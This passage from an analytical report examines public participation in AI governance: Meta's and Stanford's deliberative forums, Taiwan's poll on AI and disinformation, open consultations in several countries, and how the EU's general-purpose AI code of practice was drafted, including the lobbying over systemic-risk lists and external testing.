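3. Participants received briefing materials on 38 policy proposals, with arguments for and against.
4. They met over a weekend in small video groups, which Meta puts at 8 to 10 people each. Software moderated the discussions. It managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken and stepped in when somebody was uncivil.
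5. Each group agreed on questions, and panels of experts with competing views answered them in front of everyone.
6. Participants and controls took the survey again.

In the end, 1,545 people took part and 1,108 controls completed the second survey. The control group matters because opinions about a new technology can change within weeks for reasons unrelated to a forum. Chang and colleagues therefore calculated:

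effect of the forum = participants' change − control group's change

The table applies this to the proposal that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service even if users don't know about it. Ratings run from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

| Country | Participants before | Participants after | Participants' change | Control group's change | Effect of the forum |
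|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

German support fell by almost a full point among forum participants, but it also fell by nearly half a point in the control group, which held no discussions. The forum therefore doesn't explain the whole drop.

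This proposal had the largest change in Brazil and the United States. The largest change in Germany was a rise of 1.01 for drawing information mainly from organisations in the user's country, and in Spain it was a rise of 0.99 for using past conversations if users know about it and can see and delete their history. Across the four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so most of the 30 changes are probably real, but a few may be due to chance.

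### Better opinions or just different ones?

Some of the changes seem to reflect people thinking through a proposal's practical consequences. Before the forum, 34% of Americans and 22% of Spaniards wanted chatbots to remind users in every reply that they were talking to a machine. Afterwards the figures were 19% and 6%, while support for an occasional reminder rose by 9 and 14 points. People still wanted to be told, but apparently realised that constant reminders would be annoying.

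Participants also learned some facts. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the United States, and by 7 in Brazil. But the briefing materials contained the answers to all the knowledge questions, so better scores mainly show that people had read or discussed the materials.

The countries still disagreed after discussion. Support for making chatbots humanlike rose from 38% to 54% in Spain but slipped from 42% to 40% in Germany. This is largely a matter of taste, so neither country is wrong, but a company couldn't use these answers to choose one design for everyone.

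Chang and colleagues seem to go too far in describing the participants as highly representative and the results as generalisable to each country's population. All the participants came from panels that people choose to join, and only about 9% of those YouGov first interviewed took part. YouGov's weighting by age, gender and education doesn't correct for interest in the subject. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. The Pew Research Center found in February 2024, four months after the forum, that only 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The forum's non-users were generally more cautious than its users, so the results probably make the public look somewhat more permissive than it was.

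The comparison with the control group has a related weakness. About 74% of the controls completed the second survey, while only 39% of those invited to the forum turned up, so the two groups differed in commitment, and sometimes in opinion, before the discussions began. German participants initially rated the proposal about national sources 0.70 points lower than the controls did, and the forum seemed to raise support for this proposal more than for any other. Some of that rise may be unusually low answers returning to normal. This can't explain the Brazilian result on past conversations, because Brazilian participants started below the control group and fell further below it.

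### What Meta did with the answers

Six months after the forum, Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reported only that its teams were reviewing the findings to help plan future work. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, makes the much bigger claim that the results helped shape some of the most foundational choices in the design of its AI products. Its three examples are notifications that tell users about AI activity, the company's strategy on what chatbots remember, and a more neutral default style for AI agents.

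All three are plausible, but Meta doesn't publish what it had planned beforehand. Its competitors are the closest comparison available. OpenAI, which had no part in the forum, gave ChatGPT a memory in February 2024 and let users view it, delete items or switch it off. Meta might well have added similar controls without holding the forum.

Meta's summary also simplifies the finding about memory. It describes an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. Depending on the country, 74% to 84% of participants supported this, and 78% to 88% supported a version that also let users see and delete their history. Meta's sentence about the consensus leaves out that added condition, although the company mentions user controls elsewhere.

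Romantic chatbots are a harder test, because following the participants' answer could have reduced Meta's engagement somewhat. After the forum, at least 73% of participants in every country wanted chatbots trained to stick to friendly companionship. Meta says that participants' concern for vulnerable users informed its product strategy. But in August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. So nearly two years after the forum, Meta had at least one written rule far more permissive than the participants' answer. This doesn't disprove Meta's claims about memory and notifications, but it shows that a clear majority did not settle the matter inside the company.

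Meta says an earlier forum, on bullying in virtual worlds, played a direct role in the addition of "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for creators on its Horizon platform. Anyone can check that the tool exists, but not whether Meta would have built it without the forum.

Meta's October 2024 forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, brought together 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and had a control group of around 1,000. Participants considered 19 proposals, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. They preferred actively choosing what an agent remembers to having it remember by default or being asked only once. Participants in several countries became more favourable towards AI, and in Turkey the share who had used it rose from nearly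 70% to 84%.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* listed sensible improvements to the programme: Meta would publish more about what it did with the results, the lab would call past participants to tell them about Meta's response, and independent researchers would evaluate the data. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, lists what participants thought and names no product that changed as a result. It says the public in these countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI", provided there are transparency and user controls. This is accurate but leaves out participants' preference for active choice over defaults, a preference that would be awkward for a company that wants people to use the feature.

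### Six companies ask together

In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a similar poll on AI agents for Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, with 503 participants from India and the United States. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also preferred agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them.

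A joint forum has some advantages over a single company's. No one firm controls the questions, participants' answers reach several decision-makers at once, and a finding that six competitors have heard is harder for any of them to suppress. But questions that suit a food delivery service, a payments firm and a developer of AI models are likely to be general, and people easily agree on general answers. PayPal would presumably want customers to approve large payments whatever the public said, since it would otherwise have to deal with the complaints.

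The companies' reactions suggest that they heard little that was unwelcome. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the discussions underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which the company already focused on. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises the findings and calls public consultation an important step, but doesn't attribute any change to it. Meta says its forums often address long-term questions, so the results may influence many decisions over time. This may be true, but the longer the delay and the more decisions involved, the harder it is for an outsider to tell whether the public had any influence.

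Meta's criteria for choosing topics also keep the forums away from the decisions with the highest stakes. A topic must be significant, difficult and broad, and Meta defines broad as affecting "an entire governance category, not just a single product". That excludes the question of whether to release a particular model. The 2023 proposals covered how chatbots should behave, from the sources they cite to their use of humour, but not how much risk Meta should take or who should be able to stop it.

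### Taiwan asks about platforms

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held its own poll on 23 March 2024, on how to use AI against deepfakes, false information and forged media. The ministry organised it with the Stanford lab and a university institute, and 447 people took part, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. The Thomson Foundation has collected examples of AI-generated disinformation from around the presidential election that January.

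Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs recruited through random text messages from a government number, which gives almost anyone with a phone some chance of receiving an invitation. But its descriptions of the 450 participants don't quite match. *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* refers to everyday citizens, while the ministry elsewhere lists experts, scholars, communities and digital professionals among them. This affects how to read the results, because specialists probably have stronger views on platform regulation than most people and could sway a small group.

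The first topic was whether to strengthen large platforms' self-regulation or the government's supervision of them. A Japanese note titled *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している* ("calls for platform responsibility are declining in Taiwan's March 2024 deliberation") quotes the ministry's figures for two proposals:

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity and for identifying risks from generative AI | 88.5% | 85.3% |
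| The government should impose substantial fines on large platforms that harm information integrity by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |

Both majorities were very large, and both shrank slightly during the discussion. The note's title is therefore correct, but a politician would mainly learn from the table that six in seven participants still wanted fines after hearing the arguments against them.

In June 2023, nine months before the poll, Taiwan's legislature introduced penalties of up to seven years in prison for making or spreading deepfakes intended to influence an election, so the poll didn't lead to those penalties. In July 2024, less than four months after the poll, the legislature passed a law against fraud that requires online advertising platforms to verify who is behind their advertisements. A platform that fails in its duties can also become liable for victims' losses. Audrey Tang,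 the digital minister at the time of the poll, has said that participants proposed both the verification and the liability because they were angry about scam advertisements featuring deepfakes of celebrities.

That would be a quicker and more substantial response to a poll than any Meta reports. However, Tang is an enthusiastic advocate of such forums, and the government might have adopted similar rules without the poll because fraud was already a major political issue in Taiwan. Nearly 90% of participants favoured fines before any discussion, which suggests that legislators could have learned from an ordinary survey that strict rules would be popular. But they could not have learned from it whether people would still support the rules after hearing the counterarguments, or which duties people thought platforms should have.

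### Why Taiwan acted and Meta may not have

The obvious explanation is that legislators, unlike Meta's leaders, have to win elections. A politician who ignored 85% of the public on scam advertisements would give an opponent an easy campaign issue. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta's shareholder meetings, and most of the forum's participants have no practical way to punish him beyond using Meta's products less.

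Another difference that might matter more is that Taiwan's government was deciding what to demand of others, not of itself as Meta was. Platforms, including Meta, bear most of the cost of fines and checks on advertisers. If Taiwan had polled people on limits to the government's own use of AI for surveillance, its rate of adopting their proposals might have been closer to a company's. Likewise, Meta might readily adopt public proposals that restrict its competitors.

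A legislature's response is also much easier to check than Meta's. Laws are published and dated, so anyone can compare them with what participants proposed. Meta makes product decisions in private and chooses which ones to mention. Some of the apparent difference in uptake could therefore come from what outsiders are able to see, though the Reuters report suggests that this doesn't explain all of it.

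The Taiwanese ministry selected its topics just as Meta did, so control over the questions doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two cases. But the ministry asked about power, namely whether platforms needed more supervision, while Meta asked mostly about features.

### Colorado's law as a test

In October 2025 the lab held a deliberative poll on the proposals in a Colorado law. The state's legislature had passed the act in 2024 to protect consumers from discrimination and other foreseeable harm by AI that makes or influences decisions about them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 people respectively. Topics included work, healthcare, housing and the legal duties of companies that build or use these AI systems.

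Asking about a real law is better than asking about general principles. Participants have to consider who is responsible when an algorithm wrongly rejects somebody's rental application, and not just whether AI should be fair. The law's original text was also public before the poll began, so readers can compare it with later versions to judge how much of the participants' input was adopted.

The Colorado sample is too small to show much about the state, though. With 52 participants and 67 controls, the two groups' support for a proposal would have to differ by about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Most effects in Meta's forums were smaller than that. The national sample is large enough to detect smaller differences, but it is less relevant to Colorado's legislators, who answer to Coloradans.

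The lab also ran this poll without the state as its client, so the people who could change the law had not asked the questions. Legislators were under pressure from other groups and had postponed enforcement from February to the end of June 2026 after a dispute between consumer advocates and the technology industry, Government Technology reports. A working group convened by the governor then agreed unanimously on a revised framework, according to StateScoop. When organised interests agree on a proposal, a legislature can pass it with little opposition. A poll of 254 people is better evidence of what the uninvolved public wants, but legislators can ignore it without losing votes.

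### The sponsor's agenda

Critics of these exercises object mostly to decisions made before the participants meet. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, observed two citizens' panels that each met for three weekends. The European Commission ran one on virtual worlds in 2023, and Belgium ran one on AI in 2024 while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. Petit and Oleart argue that both panels made policies seem democratically approved when governments had already chosen them under heavy lobbying by technology companies.

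They look for the sponsor's influence in how organisers framed the subject and ran the sessions, and in what participants recommended. Both panels introduced the technology with demonstrations that resembled a trade show. Participants met as individuals, with little involvement from trade unions, political parties or campaign groups that might have questioned whether Europe needed virtual worlds at all. The recommendations largely matched existing EU policy, which favoured more investment and partnerships with private companies.

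Petit and Oleart accept that the match alone proves little, because citizens may have liked the policy. Their study has no control group, so it can't show what the panels would have recommended after a different briefing. Their account of how the organisers narrowed the discussion is more persuasive. If nobody presents the option of doing less, a recommendation to do more is weak evidence that people prefer doing more.

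Similar doubts apply to Meta's forums. In 2023 the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in all four countries. Many tried a chatbot for the first time, so they may have learned how useful chatbots are. Spending a weekend discussing chatbots as a set of design choices may also have made them seem normal. A briefing about lawsuits or energy use might have moved opinion the other way.

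The organisers' main reply is that outsiders check the materials. An advisory committee vetted the 2023 briefing and supplied many of the experts. For the six-company forum, the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights. Participants also choose the questions that the experts answer, and the lab publishes the results itself, including those that show no change in opinion. These are good protections against biased answers to the questions a poll asks, but they do much less to stop a sponsor from leaving out the question it least wants answered.

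Organisers could test for the sponsor's influence fairly cheaply by giving half the groups a briefing written by the company's critics and comparing the results. They could also reserve part of the agenda for participants' proposals. In the Collective Intelligence Project's exercise for OpenAI, participants' own statements took the top five places, so a fixed list of 38 proposals may well miss what people care about most.

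### AI mediators and simulated citizens

Deliberation is slow and expensive. YouGov had to interview more than ten people for each person who attended Meta's 2023 forum. According to Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, meeting in person in as many countries as possible would be best, but that would take a few years, and there may not be enough time. Software could reduce the effort by helping people deliberate or by replacing them.

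The Stanford platform already replaces the human moderator in every small group, which made it practical to hold well over a hundred discussions in one weekend. Meta's AI specialists are working with the lab on software that would also pick out common themes as people talk. Another system, developed at Stanford and MIT, questions people one at a time in a Socratic style. Washington, D.C. began using it in city proceedings in July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025).

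In the best-known experiment on AI mediation, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) asked small groups in Britain about divisive policies. Each member wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted a statement that the whole group might endorse, then revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those by human mediators 56% of the time. Groups also tended to be less divided afterwards.

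A preference of 56% is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Still, a mediator that is about as good as an amateur and can serve thousands of groups at once would be useful. But the system looks for wording that people can agree on and doesn't check whether their claims are true, so a group that wrongly believes a model is safe could end up with a well-written statement that it is. An AI company would also have a conflict of interest if it supplied the software that summarises what people think of AI companies. Publishing the original comments, with names removed, would let outsiders check the summary.

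Simulated citizens would save much more money, since they need no recruitment, translation or childcare. In the most encouraging study so far, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Results are worse without such interviews. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT impersonate survey respondents from brief descriptions and found that the answers varied too little and changed with small differences in the prompt.

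Predicting someone's current opinion is also easier than predicting what they will think after two days of discussion. A simulation would have had to predict that support for humanlike chatbots would rise by 16 points in Spain and fall slightly in Germany, though participants in both countries discussed the same proposals. Organisers could test whether a model can predict such changes by recording its predictions before each new forum and scoring them afterwards.

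Even an accurate simulation can use only the information its makers gave it. A nurse who notices that colleagues rely on a chatbot to check drug doses at night can raise this in a small group, but a simulation of her would include it only if somebody had asked her about it first. Simulations might be most useful for testing a briefing before real participants see it, by finding questions that are confusing or that push nearly everyone towards the same answer.

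## Open consultations and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Governments that want to hear from the public about AI usually hold an open consultation, in which they publish questions and wait for people to write in. They rarely invite a random sample of people, as Taiwan did. The replies to an open consultation are a poor guide to public opinion, but they may contain a fact or an objection that the decision-makers would otherwise have missed. Whether that information gets into the rules depends largely on who writes them and who else the writers listen to.

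### Why more replies don't make a sample representative

For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error of a percentage, at 95% confidence, is at most

1.96 × √(0.25/*n*)

This gives about 15 points for 40 people and 1 point for 10,000. The formula works because chance alone decides who is in the sample, so it doesn't apply when people choose to take part.

Suppose 30% of a country's adults want stricter rules on AI, and they are three times as likely as the other adults to answer a consultation. Then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, of the replies will call for stricter rules. If the other adults are three times as likely to answer, only 12.5% will. Officials can't tell which situation they are in, because the people who didn't reply left no record of their views. With ten thousand replies, chance would shift the 56% by no more than about a point, but the figure would still be 26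 points above the true 30%, which is about the typical error from asking three people chosen at random.

When most people don't reply, even a slight difference in willingness to reply makes the results less accurate. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) studied surveys taken before the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's supporters were a little less likely than others to report their choice. The correlation between supporting Trump and reporting a choice was only about 0.005 in size. Meng calculated that 2.3 million responses with this flaw were no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

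### Searching for the one useful comment

An open consultation makes more sense as a search for information. Suppose one adult in 10,000 knows about a flaw in a proposed rule. A random sample of 1,000 adults has less than a 10% chance of including anyone who does. But a country with 20 million adults has 2,000 such people. If one in a hundred of them writes in, officials will receive about 20 comments describing the flaw, and one is enough if they can check it.

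A comment like that can be just as valuable when its author is atypical or has a stake in the outcome. A trade association that wants a later deadline may still be right that the current one is impossible. It would therefore be better to list the distinct points, check each one and record what happened to it than to count replies.

Reading 10,000 comments at five minutes each would take one person about 21 working weeks. Officials under pressure will skim, sort by keyword or prioritise organisations they recognise, so a comment from an unknown engineer is the easiest to miss.

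### Three governments ask about AI

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The American one, run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), was about models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, so anyone can run or modify the models. The other two covered AI policy more broadly.

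| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| How people heard of it | Official register, speeches at think tanks | Government website, discussion paper, town hall, 11 roundtables | Ministry website and social media |
| Written replies | 326 | 510, of which 447 are public | 73 |
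| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Individuals, 36% of the public replies | Academics, 58% |
| Evidence that officials used the replies | A speech saying the agency had "listened to concerns" | A report linking concerns to planned measures | A statement that comments had improved the text |

None of the three made much effort to reach people who weren't already following AI policy. The NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the invitation, and one respondent said it was hard to find. The ministry posted about the consultation on social media five days before the deadline.

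Australia did more, and a scandal may also have made Australians more inclined to write in about AI. While the country's consultation was open, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from people on welfare.

The narrow range of respondents is a better reason for concern than their small number. Aaronson and Moreno complain that less than 1% of each population responded, but this is an odd standard, because 1% of Americans would be more than three million comments, which no agency could read, and they still wouldn't be a random sample. Individuals made up a large share of respondents to the American consultation, but this doesn't show that it reached the wider public, since people who have a view on model weights probably work with them or worry about them professionally. Anonymous commenters there strongly favoured open models.

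Colombia showed the least evidence of using the public's comments. The ministry published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant contributions. Six days is long enough to read 73 comments, but the ministry didn't mark what it had changed, so readers can't check its claim from the roadmap alone.

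Australia's interim report is the exception. It addresses particular submissions, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from an anonymous individual, and links requests for specialist oversight to a temporary expert group that would design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless conclude that no government was truly responsive. This seems a little harsh on Australia, though appointing a temporary group is one of the easier ways for a government to respond to criticism. Their study provides evidence about whether governments used the comments, but it didn't assess whether any comment made a policy better.

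These three cases don't seem unusual. *Missing Persons* compared 68 nations and the EU, 43 of which had an AI strategy by October 2022. Only 13 of the 43 had openly invited public comment on their strategy, and four of those 13 provided evidence that the comments had helped shape the final text.

### Ten thousand comments on the US AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on a national plan for AI. It received more than 10,000 in about five weeks, roughly 30 times as many as the NTIA had received, and published them in April. The plan appeared in July.

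An executive order in January had already set the plan's aim of sustaining American dominance in AI, so the consultation could influence how the government pursued that aim but could hardly change the aim itself. More than 400 people from film, television and music signed a submission asking the government not to weaken copyright protection for the benefit of AI companies. OpenAI asked the government to protect companies' freedom to train models on copyrighted work and to shield them from the growing number of state laws.

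The plan doesn't settle the copyright question. It tells federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding, which goes some way toward what OpenAI wanted. The administration already favoured lighter regulation, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's submission had any effect.

### Thirteen people hold the pen in Brussels

The European Union left a much better record when it wrote its code of practice. The AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The code is a voluntary way to comply, and companies that don't sign it can satisfy the law by other means.

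The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One was Yoshua Bengio, among the world's most cited computer scientists. Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, other businesses, universities, campaign groups and rightsholder associations attended the online opening session in September 2024. The process was therefore open, but more to interested parties than to ordinary citizens.

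Three drafts followed, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission describes it as the work of 13 experts with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the code was adequate (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

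The chairs and vice-chairs explained many of their changes during drafting. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) report 427 submissions to an initial consultation and 354 responses to the first draft. After many of the commitments, they describe what respondents had asked for and how the drafters responded. They usually refer to "providers" or "some respondents" instead of naming anyone, but they still published far more explanation than the NTIA or Colombia's ministry did.

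One of these explanations shows how a self-interested objection can improve a rule. The first draft required a company's report to the AI Office to match the documents it used internally to decide on a release. Some respondents warned that lawyers might then insist on approving any research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. That would have discouraged research into the very risks the rule was meant to reveal. The drafters dropped the requirement and asked for the reasoning behind the decision instead. The change gave companies some privacy, but the objection was still a good one, and someone who had never worked in a large company might not have thought of it.

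However, only five weeks separated the first two drafts, and the drafters admitted that they had concentrated on clarifications and might not yet have addressed the parts they left unchanged.

### Which risks must a company look for?

The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The second draft gave the example of a model that many organisations build into systems for making important decisions about people. A weaker category below the mandatory list covered risks to "consider", such as privacy violations and major accidents.

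*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that confidential lobby papers from Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for discrimination to be moved to the weaker category. The third draft made this change. Civil society groups protested, and CAIDP, a policy centre that took part in three of the working groups, wrote that the draft was moving away from the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights.

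According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the drafters reasoned that businesses that build products on a model should answer for human rights violations, because the model's developer can't know about every use. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also supported the drafters, since it covers risks specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights that spreads at scale, so the other side could cite it too.

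The change probably made the code worse on coverage. Suppose 5,000 employers use the same model to sort job applications, and it slightly undervalues applicants with foreign names. Each employer may see too few cases to notice, and an applicant rejected by one will face the same bias at the next. The developer is best placed to discover the pattern. The change also does badly on resistance to self-interest, because the companies that asked for it would otherwise have had to do the testing. It does better on practicality, because a developer can't test a hiring system that doesn't exist yet, though the developer could test the model on a standard set of applications.

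The final code restored part of what the third draft had removed. Discrimination is still not on the mandatory list, but developers must also list other risks from the model that could be systemic, according to Gilbert + Tobin. Members of the European Parliament had pressed for stronger protection. One of them, Brando Benifei, said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights but that model providers had also obtained important concessions, as reported in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The weakness of the compromise is that each company makes the first judgement about which other risks count.

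*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register that argues for lighter duties on developers, also sought to shorten the mandatory list. It asked the drafters to make harmful manipulation optional, arguing that manipulation depends on how a finished product uses a model and is hard to measure in the model itself. The drafters kept it mandatory. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but its framework for meeting European and Californian rules covers manipulation, so the European rules widened the range of risks the company covers. There is less evidence that the consultation caused this, since manipulation was on the drafters' list from the start.

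### Who checks the company's tests?

The first draft called for outsiders to test models with systemic risk, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. Some respondents wanted a stricter requirement and others wanted none. Providers argued that there were few qualified assessors, and that outside testing might be unnecessary and burdensome and could become a system of official approval before release. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing before release.

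Oliver and colleagues tried to satisfy both sides. Their second draft required a company to use outside assessors before release only if it couldn't show that its model was no riskier than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. A company that searched in good faith and found nobody suitable could rely on its own staff and explain why. A company that did use outside assessors could reject their conclusions, as long as it recorded its disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

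Respondents of every kind had asked who would count as an adequate assessor, and the second draft specified that assessors needed expertise in the risk, technical skill, secure handling of information and independence from the company. This clearly made the rule easier to carry out. It also helped with accuracy, because an outside test by an unqualified or dependent firm may be worse than none if it gives people false confidence.

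The third draft still required outside evaluators. The lobby paper from the German register proposed that the drafters "encourage" their use instead, again on the grounds that few experts existed and standards were immature. That proposal failed too. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki says the final rule requires independent external evaluators to test the model unless it is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, or the company can't appoint anyone qualified.

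| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take discrimination off the mandatory list | Google and Microsoft | Granted in the third draft; the final code partly compensates |
| Take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list | Lobby paper in the German register | Refused |
| Make external evaluation voluntary | Some respondents to the first draft, later the same lobby paper | Refused, but with two exemptions |
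| Make external testing before release mandatory | Other participants | Granted, subject to the same exemptions |
| Define who counts as a qualified assessor | Every group of respondents | Granted in the second draft |

The final rule is better than a voluntary one on accuracy and resistance to self-interest, because a company under commercial pressure has the most reason to skip an outside test when the test might delay a release. The exemptions are reasonable in principle, since a full outside evaluation adds little when a nearly identical model has just had one.

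The exemptions could still weaken the rule considerably. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, which mostly measure what a model can do, not how often it exceeds its instructions. Small differences could also accumulate. If each new model were 5% riskier than the one before, still counted as similar, and could serve as the comparison for the next, the tenth would be 63% riskier than the last model outsiders had tested (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). The exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator is also weak, because the company itself conducts the search.

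Neither provision sets an acceptable level of risk. Under the second draft, signatories had to define and justify a level of risk they would consider unacceptable, but they could largely choose that level themselves.

### Complaints about privileged access

The harshest criticism of the process was about access to the drafters. Developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 US companies among those invited, nearly half the total.

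About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked. They couldn't unmute themselves, and there was no chat. The drafters didn't hold a dedicated workshop for civil society until after the third draft. A campaigner who took part said participants were told then that only minor changes were still possible.

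Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected the charge, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's own announcement, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), which says that providers would meet the chairs in special workshops as well as take part in the plenary, because they were the main companies the code addressed.

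That was a better defence than Regnier's. Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, and they have to carry out the rules. Google also had a point when it complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers. But being outnumbered matters little in a process without votes. Access to the drafters matters more, because a company can answer their doubts in an hour of conversation but can't respond to them in a written comment.

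The Commission could have reduced this advantage with little effort by giving all participants minutes of the provider workshops, as it had promised. Participants could then have corrected or challenged what the companies had said. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources say they never received the minutes. Its investigation calls for some caution because it relies partly on anonymous participants and the group campaigns against corporate lobbying, but the Commission could easily refute this claim by producing the minutes.

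The campaigners were also concerned about the three consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Participants said that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone had won a partner award from Microsoft, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Euronews (2025) reported that the campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. They aren't evidence that anyone distorted a summary either, but publishing the summaries beside the original comments would have let people check.

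Developers' access clearly didn't let them dictate the code, since their wishes prevailed on discrimination but not on manipulation or voluntary testing. They also had influence outside meetings because they could refuse to sign. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. The US government was also pressing the Commission, and late in the process leading American companies got exclusive access to the latest text, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta refused. The concessions that the drafters made to win Meta over therefore failed, though they may have helped secure other companies' signatures.

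### What early enforcement shows

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers now include demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls.

The Commission has since opened three channels for reporting problems. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists a complaints tool for individuals and organisations, a channel for businesses that build on another provider's model, and an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. These resemble open consultations in that respondents select themselves, which is a strength here because an employee who knows that a company skipped an outside evaluation doesn't need to be representative. But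 the channels only make it easier to report a breach, and it is too early to say whether the Commission will act on the reports or whether the code's two exemptions will become routine.

Part of the code may conflict with the AI Act. In October 2025 the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman that the code excuses companies from reporting missing data on energy use, although the Act requires disclosure (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Ombudswoman then asked the Commission to clarify its position, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Her request doesn't mean that he is right, but if he is, 13 experts and more than 1,000 participants produced an exemption that the law doesn't allow.

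## Decisions to release, pause or accept risk in frontier AI

Under the EU code, companies are to assess their most capable models before release, but each company largely decides how much risk is too much. OpenAI made two such decisions in less than eight weeks in 2026. It delayed GPT-6 Astra and then released it with restrictions, and it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's published accounts mention no public input into either decision.

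### Releasing one model and shelving the next

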